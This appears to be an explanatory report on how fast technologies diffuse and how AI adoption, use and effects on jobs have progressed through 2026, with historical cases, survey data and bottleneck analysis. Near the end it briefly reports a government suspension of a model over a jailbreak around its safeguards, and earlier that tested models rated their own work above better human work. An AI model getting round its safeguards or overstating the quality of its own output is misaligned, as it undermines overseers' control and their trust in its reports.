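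Even a large correction to the level of productivity may not explain the slowdown after 2004. If the 15.9 per cent gap had built up evenly over thirty years, the official figures would have understated growth by about half a percentage point every year, both before and after the slowdown began. Mismeasurement could account for the whole American slowdown only if the yearly error had grown by about 1.5 percentage points after 2004.

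### How long other technologies took

Computers reached most countries faster than earlier technologies had. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. An earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average lag at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, so lags of ten and eighty years were both common. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 per cent.

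Comin and Hobijn used the shape of each country's usage curve to infer when the country started using a technology. In their model, a technology arrives as a series of versions. The first few add a lot to its usefulness and later ones add less, so use climbs steeply at first and then more gently. The more sharply a country's curve is still bending, the more recently the country started. About two-thirds of the estimates were precise and plausible.

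These adoption lags end when a country begins to use a technology, so they are shorter than the full diffusion lag. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took another 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual use. Some were much faster, such as hybrid corn, a more productive type of seed, which took 4 to 12 years.

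*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the estimates to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with an average lag of 41 years. The table gives a selection.

| Technology | Invention, as dated in the study | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
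| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies seem to spread faster. In these data, the lag is about 1.1 per cent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 62 years. Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been shortening throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before computers. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, also reports that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

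For technologies invented after 1990, Fink and colleagues found that lags shrank by 5.7 per cent a year, but this is weak evidence of a new era. All three of these technologies are generations of mobile network, and each could draw on some of the masts and customers of the one before. The data measure deployment rather than adoption, because they count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. They also end in 2023, 14 years after the launch of 4G, so the average leaves out any country where 4G took longer than that.

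Early adoption also doesn't guarantee heavy use. Across all 31 technologies, developing countries used what they had adopted about half as intensively as rich countries did.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Some of the longest delays occurred inside organisations that had the means to act. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, automated its switchboards. Operators originally connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

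AT&T had plenty of capital and expert engineers, and it made its own equipment. It also had a strong reason to automate, because as cities grew, the operators' work grew faster than the number of customers. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators.

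AT&T was slow to adopt automatic telephone switching partly because the early equipment wasn't good enough. The company's trials in the early 1900s found it no better or cheaper than operators, and it took about another decade to match their speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to install it in large cities, where engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent.

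But besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped confused callers. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T added letters to the dial. Before a city could switch over, the company had to replace telephones and directories, teach people to dial and sometimes put up a new building. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

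Feigenbaum and Gross built a model in which automating one task can raise costs even if the machine does it better than a person. In a simplified case with two tasks, switching and billing, the total cost is 1 before any savings. Automating either task saves 0.1. Doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves 0.15 because they fit together. Automating only one task therefore raises the total cost from 0.85 to 0.9.

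| Switching | Billing | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 |
| By machine | By hand | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| By machine | By machine | 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65 |

Replacing only the operators raises the running cost, while replacing the whole system lowers it by almost a quarter. The company must decide whether that saving justifies the cost of the change.

AT&T worked out how to do this, but took another 59 years to finish. Dial telephones made up 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The remaining exchanges were mostly small, and automatic switching was worth much less there because a town with a tenth as many subscribers as a city has only about a hundredth as many possible connections. Of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's data, 98 per cent had begun to automate by 1940, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the top 500.

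The change to dialling was gradual for the country but sudden for many towns, because most of the cities in the data were small enough to convert all at once. After a city switched, its number of telephone operators fell by almost half, although telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics.

AT&T might have been slow to automate because it was a regulated monopoly, though Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation encouraged it to buy machinery, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state monopolies ran both networks, so neither case shows what competing companies would have done. In America, a few small independent companies installed Strowger's machine years before AT&T did, often in rural places where they could not easily provide operators day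 and night.

### When waiting is the sensible choice

People may also be slow to adopt a technology because it isn't yet worth buying. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors slowly until about 1940, although an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s. Many economists concluded that farmers had waited too long. One estimated that twice as many farmers in the Midwestern corn belt should have owned tractors in 1929 as actually did.

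Manuelli and Seshadri argue that most of these farmers were right to wait. The price of a tractor stayed about the same while its quality, by their index, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, then doubled between 1940 and 1950. The rise made horses expensive to use, because working with them took more labour.

A farmer might have worked a field with horses for 300 dollars a year in feed and upkeep plus 600 hours of labour, or with a tractor for 500 dollars plus 200 hours. At a wage of 30 cents an hour, horses would cost 480 dollars and the tractor 560. At 60 cents, horses would cost 660 dollars and the tractor 620. A doubling of wages would therefore make the tractor worth buying, even if the tractor itself hadn't changed. A better tractor that did the same work for 400 dollars instead of 500, with the same labour, would have been worth buying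 even at the lower wage.

To test this explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri modelled farmers who could rent any machine and always chose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses and labour. When they used the actual prices, wages and tractor quality, the model closely matched the real spread of tractors, including its S-shape. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and holding tractor quality at its 1910 level instead produced a much larger shortfall.

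The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because they chose some of the model's settings to match tractor use in 1910 and 1960. Farm employment is a fairer test, since they did not design the model to explain it. The model's predictions for farm employment had a correlation of 0.73 with the real figures. Their results show that a slow S-curve can arise without friction (obstacles such as a shortage of credit or information), but do not rule out that some farmers faced such obstacles.

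Tractors also became useful for different kinds of farming at different times. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that early tractors suited only a few crops and tasks. Farmers who could use them adopted them quickly, but adoption looked slow in the national total because tractors could not spread further until manufacturers made them more versatile.

Other long lags also seem to be partly time spent waiting for a better product. Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, so much of solar power's average lag of 56 years passed while it was too expensive for ordinary use. Steam's 80-year lag includes decades of work on the engine. Manuelli and Seshadri give the diesel locomotive as another example. It first ran in America in 1924 but became common only in the 1940s and 1950s, after it had improved and wages had risen. They also suggest that the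 price of oil drove the growth of nuclear power in the 1970s, but this example is weaker because safety rules and public opposition mattered too.

### Which delays better technology removes

A better product shortens the delay when the existing one is too poor or too expensive, but it may do little for a firm that cannot reorganise. In Nelson and Phelps's gap-closing model, use closes a fraction h of its gap with capability C each year. If AI today is like an early tractor, test scores exaggerate C and less capability is going unused than it seems. Use should rise soon after AI becomes reliable and cheap enough. If AI is more like the automatic switchboard, h is low, and a better system may mainly widen the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for.

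An S-shaped adoption curve fits either explanation, but new organisations can help distinguish them because they have no old system to rearrange. If start-ups adopt a technology quickly and established firms don't, the obstacle is probably organisational. If neither group adopts it, the technology is probably not ready.

A large enough improvement can also overcome an organisational obstacle. In the telephone example, machine switching with manual billing cost 0.90, compared with 0.85 for doing both by hand. If automating switching saved 0.2 instead of 0.1, the mixed system would cost 0.80, and the company could profitably install the machine without changing its billing. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker could also overcome such an obstacle, as could AI that reorganised the firm itself.

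### What past technologies can show about AI

The earlier technologies could do little of the work of fitting themselves into an organisation. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, and a switchboard could not plan a new numbering system. AI might do much of this work, including writing the software that connects it to a firm's records and teaching staff to use it. Past delays may therefore be a poor guide where the main shortage was skilled labour or know-how, but they are more relevant where firms must wait for equipment or someone's consent. Even if a machine could have planned AT&T's whole conversion, the company would still have needed thousands of new telephones, regulators' approval of new prices and customers willing to dial.

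The choice of cases also biases the averages, because Fink and colleagues deliberately selected technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This leaves out failures such as supersonic passenger aircraft, which entered service in 1976 and stopped flying in 2003 without becoming common. The average of 41 years therefore describes only technologies that succeeded, and a new technology may never spread.

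Case studies may have the opposite bias, because economists looking for the causes of delay tend to choose slow technologies. Feigenbaum and Gross mention that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century and had large effects on health without major changes in how doctors worked. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard comparisons for AI, but three cases are too few to establish how long the delay usually lasts for a general-purpose technology.

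If AI shortened the delay, workers might have much less time to adjust. In a model by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts the hours that people work for employers by 4.6 per cent. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of one per cent. Hours fall because businesses need time to expand after their costs drop, so the loss would be smaller if AI also helped them grow faster.

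## How fast AI has spread so far

In August 2026, 60.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. But workers used it for only 5.3 per cent of their working hours, and by their own estimates it saved 2.1 per cent of all hours worked. These figures come from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, presented in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. AI has already gained users without the long delays of steam and electricity, but measured by hours of work, it has only begun to spread.

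Access to AI, the number of people using it, the amount of work they do with it, and its effect on output or jobs can grow at different speeds.

### Access and use

By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). In some countries more than half the population used AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent.

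At work, access also depends on employers. Human Progress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly* cites a Gallup poll in which the share of US employees who said their organisation had integrated AI tools rose from 41 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the second. In that second quarter, 45 per cent of workers told Bick, Blandin and Deming that they used generative AI for their job. The figure was 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

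The August survey then found 40.5 per cent, a drop of almost five points. The nine surveys so far have averaged about 4,500 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large. A change in who answered might explain it, and the share also dipped two points in late 2024 before recovering. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists another survey, by Hartley and colleagues, in which use at work declined.

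People are also using AI more often. The share of American adults who use it at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, which draws on polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos.

Surveys of AI use at work give very different results depending on who responds and what counts as use. Gallup asked 23,717 employees in February 2026 how often they used AI in their jobs (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The US Census Bureau asks businesses directly.

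| Survey | Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Senior executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Employees | Using AI at work at any time in the year | About 50% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming, August 2026 | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for one's job | 40.5% |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Employees | Using AI at work daily or weekly | 28% |
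| Census Bureau, October 2026 | Businesses with employees | Using AI in any part of the business in the past two weeks | 24% |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts a shop with three employees as much as a company with thirty thousand. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with about 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50. For the survey, the Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million.

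The Census series also contains a jump caused by a change in the question rather than in AI use. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share saying yes had risen from 3.7 to 10 per cent in two years. When the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, the share immediately rose to 17 per cent, a larger increase than in the previous two years. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which may affect the answers again.

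### How much work people do with AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate hours by asking workers how many days they used AI in the past week and how long they used it each day. The answers are ranges, and the economists take the midpoint, according to the notes on FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. If somebody used AI on five days for one to four hours a day, the estimate is 12.5 hours, but the true total could be from 5 to 20.

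The share of all working hours spent with AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 5.3 per cent in August, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Taken at face value, the August figures imply that an hour spent with AI saves about 24 minutes. For the 40 per cent of workers who use AI, this saves about two hours in a 40-hour week.

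*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that people use AI across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Two people with nearly the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all, which suggests that AI's capabilities only partly explain who uses it.

The hours people spend using AI are becoming a weaker measure of its spread, because they count people's time and not the work AI does. If a programmer spends ten minutes describing a task and leaves an AI agent to finish it, that counts as ten minutes of use, even if the task would once have taken all day. If people delegate more, the share of hours spent with AI could fall while AI does more of the work.

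Users appear to be handing more work over to AI. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of conversations in which users gave Anthropic's Claude a complete task rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of uses were automation, compared with about half of conversations in the ordinary chat product. These figures cover one company's customers in 2025, and part of the change may come from new kinds of customer rather than changed habits.

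Company records also show much faster growth than surveys do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. The amount of text the product generated for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025, so these existing customers accounted for about half of the increase.

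Seven times as much text does not necessarily mean seven times as much work, since a model may write longer answers. All five researchers also worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. OpenAI's publicly traded American customers were larger than other public companies and spent more on research, so smaller firms may not follow the same path. But the growth among existing customers shows that firms kept using AI after buying it.

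### Output and jobs

Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3 per cent said AI had increased it and 2.0 per cent said AI had reduced it (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Only about 18 per cent of businesses were using AI at the time, so the 4.3 per cent that reported a change could be nearly a quarter of those that used it. The answers about employment had been almost the same two years earlier.

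In the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week on average. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

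Payroll records up to March 2026 are consistent with what the executives reported. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries by how much of their work language models could affect. From the end of 2022, workplaces that already existed lost jobs equal to 14.7 per cent of 2019 employment in more exposed industries and 12.5 per cent in less exposed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. New workplaces added more jobs than these workplaces lost, and they did not open faster in the more exposed industries.

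This result rules out less than it seems to. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts a sharp loss of hours if AI's efficiency rises suddenly, but only a tiny loss if it rises gradually. The sharp loss would have been unmistakable in payroll data, but the tiny one could not be distinguished from no effect at all.

The effects of AI may appear first in hiring, particularly of young people. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks jobs through online professional profiles, repeated the comparison and found a gap of 20 per cent by August 2026. For workers of all ages, the gap was 7 per cent. In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard used official records to rule out any effect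 on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after adoption. The Danish result is more precise, but it dates from 2025, and records of people already in work would reveal little about a fall in hiring.

AI may also be creating firms too new to appear in payroll data. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found 10 to 20 per cent more business formation in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a company.

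The time savings that workers report could easily fail to show up in official productivity figures. The savings rose from 1.6 per cent of working hours in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Even if firms had turned every saved hour into extra output, productivity growth would have been only about a third of a percentage point higher each year. American productivity growth has varied by far more than that since the 1970s, for reasons economists still dispute. Firms that spend the saved time reorganising would also lower the official figures at first, as the productivity J-curve predicts. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reported by TechInformed, did find gains, which varied by sector and looked strongest in finance and highly skilled services.

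Spending on AI can raise output before anyone works more productively. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested 412 billion dollars in 2025, equal to about 1.3 per cent of American GDP. Building a data centre in Texas adds to output whether or not its computers later save anyone time.

### Call centres

If AI is already replacing workers, call centres are a likely place, because their staff mostly talk or type and a company can direct customers to a chatbot without redesigning a factory. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) found that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

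In the Philippines, whose economy depends heavily on this work, the industry association reported that its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* in The Straits Times (November 2026). The two findings are compatible, because the association's figure includes firms that do other office work for foreign clients, and companies in rich countries may be closing their own call centres and sending the remaining calls to Manila. The association also has an interest in reporting growth.

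The timing alone cannot show that chatbots caused the worldwide decline. Even if they caused all of it, a fall of 5.3 per cent in nearly three years is gradual, although it reversed more than a decade of growth. Many of the workers have found other jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

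### AI and earlier technologies at the same age

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with electricity, the personal computer (PC) and the internet by counting years from what they consider each technology's first usable product. For AI they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. By this count, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the PC did. The table also gives a second starting date for three of the four technologies.

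| Technology | Start of the count | Use reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Power line from Niagara Falls, 1896 | A tenth of factory power | 8 |
| Electric motors | Edison's first power station, 1882 | A tenth of factory power | 22 |
| PC | First mass-market models, 1977 | 46% of workers | 16 |
| PC | IBM PC, 1981 | 46% of workers | 12 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 42% of workers | 6 |
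| AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 45% of workers | 7 |
| AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 45% of workers | 3.5 |

AI has spread faster than the PC whichever starting dates one uses, but whether it has spread faster than the internet depends on the dates. GPT-2 is a questionable starting point for AI. It could write passable paragraphs, but few people had a use for it at work, whereas people bought the PCs of 1977 and ran programs on them. If a research tool counts as a usable product, the internet's starting date should arguably be in the 1980s, when universities were already using it. If AI's starting point is ChatGPT instead, AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet. Esposito and Zhang's starting date for electricity, fourteen years after Edison began selling power, also makes electricity look quicker to spread.

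Another weakness of the comparison is that part of AI's speed comes from decades of earlier investment. Anyone with a PC and an internet connection could use ChatGPT on the day it appeared, without new wires or machines. The figure for electric motors is also a share of power rather than of workers. The nearest equivalent for AI is its 5.3 per cent of working hours, which is much less impressive than 45 per cent of workers. Still, AI reached that share less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, while electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, seventeen years after Edison's power station opened.

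### What AI can finish on its own

Slow effects on jobs might mean that firms are leaving capable AI unused, or that AI has not been good enough to do the jobs. The Remote Labor Index helps distinguish these explanations by giving AI agents freelance projects that clients paid people to do and counting how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

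The value to a client changes less smoothly than these scores. Suppose a freelancer charges 100 dollars for a project, an AI attempt costs 5 dollars, and checking the result costs 20. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. With a success rate of p, the average cost is

5 + 20 + 100 × (1 − p).

Trying AI first costs an average of 122.50 dollars at 2.5 per cent and 104 dollars at 21 per cent, so the client is better off without it in both cases. At 41.3 per cent the average falls to 83.70 dollars, and AI becomes worth using. Under these assumptions, clients had no financial reason to use AI for such projects in October 2025, however easy it was to adopt.

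Epoch AI got a less favourable result when it tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any of the tasks, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). When people graded the work against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

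Work that reaches 82 per cent of the standard can still save an employee time, but somebody has to find and fix what falls short. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so a firm can't safely leave the checking to them. Epoch AI is a small research organisation, and its tasks are probably harder than most office work. Still, its trial shows that benchmark scores can exaggerate how much useful capability firms are leaving unused.

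The payroll data end in March 2026, only five months after the best agent was completing one freelance project in forty, so they provide little evidence of how quickly firms will adopt AI that can complete two in five.

### Whether AI is spreading unusually fast

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that people are adopting AI at unprecedented speed. They distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. In 2025 they put daily use of OpenAI's "thinking" models at under 1 per cent, but that figure was soon obsolete. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that use rose dramatically after the release that August of GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think at length.

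That episode supports both sides. It shows that a capability can sit unused for almost a year after its release, but a product change then ended much of the delay at once. In the gap-closing model of adoption, GPT-5 raised h, the rate at which use catches up with capability. But people don't have to change how they work to get a better answer automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect changes in how people work to be the slow part.

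They also criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until people's friends join, and Netflix began with few films and charged a subscription. Much of ChatGPT's early growth came from curious people trying it, and a year later it apparently had only about 200 million users. The criticism is sound, but growth continued, and leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026.

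Narayanan and Kapoor think AI seems to be spreading so fast because slow deployment no longer shields people from having to decide whether to use a new technology. A household in the 1990s might have waited years for PCs to become cheaper, then learned to use the internet while it was still slow and had few websites. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

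Appel and colleagues argue the opposite, that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. It is useful for many tasks, runs on equipment people already own and needs no special training, because users just type or speak. They cite a Gallup survey in which the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20 to 40 per cent in two years. Appel and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells AI, but they also found a limit similar to those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A model needs the right background information for complex work, and some firms may have to spend heavily on organising their data before they can supply it.

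There is strong evidence that the number of AI users has grown unusually fast. Nobody can yet tell whether the amount of work done with AI has too, because the same data fit very different forecasts. If the share of working hours spent with AI keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it did between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, it will reach half in about 30 years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will take about eight. Both estimates roughly double if the series ends with the lower August figure.

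A few more years of survey data would distinguish between these paths, provided that researchers find a way to count the work people delegate. Records like OpenAI's could settle the question sooner, because they show when each organisation joined. If use per employee depends mainly on how long an organisation has had AI, then learning and reorganisation are limiting how fast use grows, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right to expect decades. If use rises sharply among both old and new customers whenever a better model appears, then the quality of AI has been the main obstacle, and its effects could follow its abilities much more closely than electricity's did.

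## What slows AI's effects when people decide how it is used

Some delays in AI's effects would disappear if AI got better, while others would remain however good it became. They fall into four groups. Consent bottlenecks depend on people's agreement and include licensing laws, liability, professional rules, workers' resistance and distrust. Organisational bottlenecks come from missing know-how and from routines that suit older methods. Physical bottlenecks come from chips, power, machines and the time experiments take. Demand becomes a bottleneck when people don't want much more of something even when AI makes it cheap.

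| Bottleneck | Example | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A state must license a driverless car | A better safety record, a new law, public trust |
| Organisation and know-how | Staff can't tell which tasks to give to AI | Training, redesigned jobs, AI that fits itself into the firm |
| Physical | A drug trial has to follow patients over time | More equipment, simultaneous tests, simulation |
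| Demand | People have only so many hours to watch films | New products, higher incomes |

Most delays have a mixture of causes. A useful test of how much one obstacle contributes is to ask how much sooner the effect would come if that obstacle disappeared overnight.

### Permission to use AI

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Three cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes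 and other complex conditions.

The order took effect on 11 November and applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California.

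The order still allowed Waymo's cars to drive on city streets. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the regulator acted because of the danger. Part of the problem was a lack of capability, since the regulator would have had much less reason to act if the cars had recognised every closed lane. But even with better software, the cars can't return to the freeway until officials are convinced that it works.

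Governments can also withdraw consent within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the company received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the order gave no details.

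The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned gradually, and Mythos 5 went first to American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a model whose abilities had not changed.

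### Knowing how to use it

Sarma and colleagues describe two experiments in which access to AI did not always improve people's work. Consultants at the Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it. In 2025 METR found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's AI is much better than the systems in either experiment, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. But people who misjudge where AI helps will still use it for the wrong tasks, and may not notice.

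AI companies have started to supply the missing know-how themselves. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI's engineers have worked directly with farmers on tailored pesticide advice. As long as people provide this kind of help, it expands slowly, because each customer has different equipment, records and habits.

An organisation that is reluctant to adopt an AI product may also be right to doubt it. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's views, repeats their example of a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that refused to install it would have looked slow to adopt AI, but its patients would have lost little.

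### Waiting for the physical world

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug meant to treat scarring of the lungs. Regulators normally require such a drug to pass a large late-stage trial before they approve it, and these trials usually take years, no matter how quickly the drug was found.

This delay comes partly from physical limits and partly from the need for consent. If regulators approved rentosertib tomorrow, patients could take it almost at once, but nobody would know whether it worked. Doctors can find out only by following treated and untreated patients long enough to see a difference. If an AI system designed a better drug in an afternoon, that drug would still need its own trial.

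In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate about AI and economic growth, the economist Matt Clancy lists many other physical limits. Crops need time to grow, and engineers have to build rockets before they can learn from launching them. A robot may learn a trade no faster than an apprentice if nobody has recorded the data it needs. His opponent, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, is less concerned about shortages of materials. He argues that a material could hold back the whole economy only if it were vital, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that great effort could not increase the supply tenfold.

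Electricity may be a tighter limit, because AI needs it for training and everyday use. Bengio and colleagues say that limits on energy and data could slow AI progress itself before 2030.

### When people don't want much more

AI could also transform an industry without much effect on the economy. Suppose AI makes translation a hundred times cheaper and people respond by ordering twice as much. They then spend only 2 per cent of what they did before. Clancy expects this wherever AI meets few obstacles but demand doesn't grow much. Those industries might improve explosively and shrink to a tiny share of output.

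People also sometimes care more about having a human present than about the result. They pay for concerts although they can hear better performances on recordings, and many prefer a teacher in the room. In other work, rivals' efforts cancel out. If two companies use AI to write advertisements for competing products, each may have to spend more just to keep its customers.

### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

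Most work needs many things to go right, so the weakest part can limit the whole. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, despite the quality of its other parts. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the accident to explain the work of the economist Charles Jones, who calls such parts "weak links".

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and AI can take over steps that fill 90 of those weeks. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes ten weeks, so it can go at most ten times as fast. More generally, if AI takes over steps that fill a share p of the time and does them k times as fast as people, then

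speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k).

With AI ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 weeks. With AI a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 weeks, and any further increase in speed would save less than a week. Halving the ten weeks that faster AI doesn't shorten would save five weeks.

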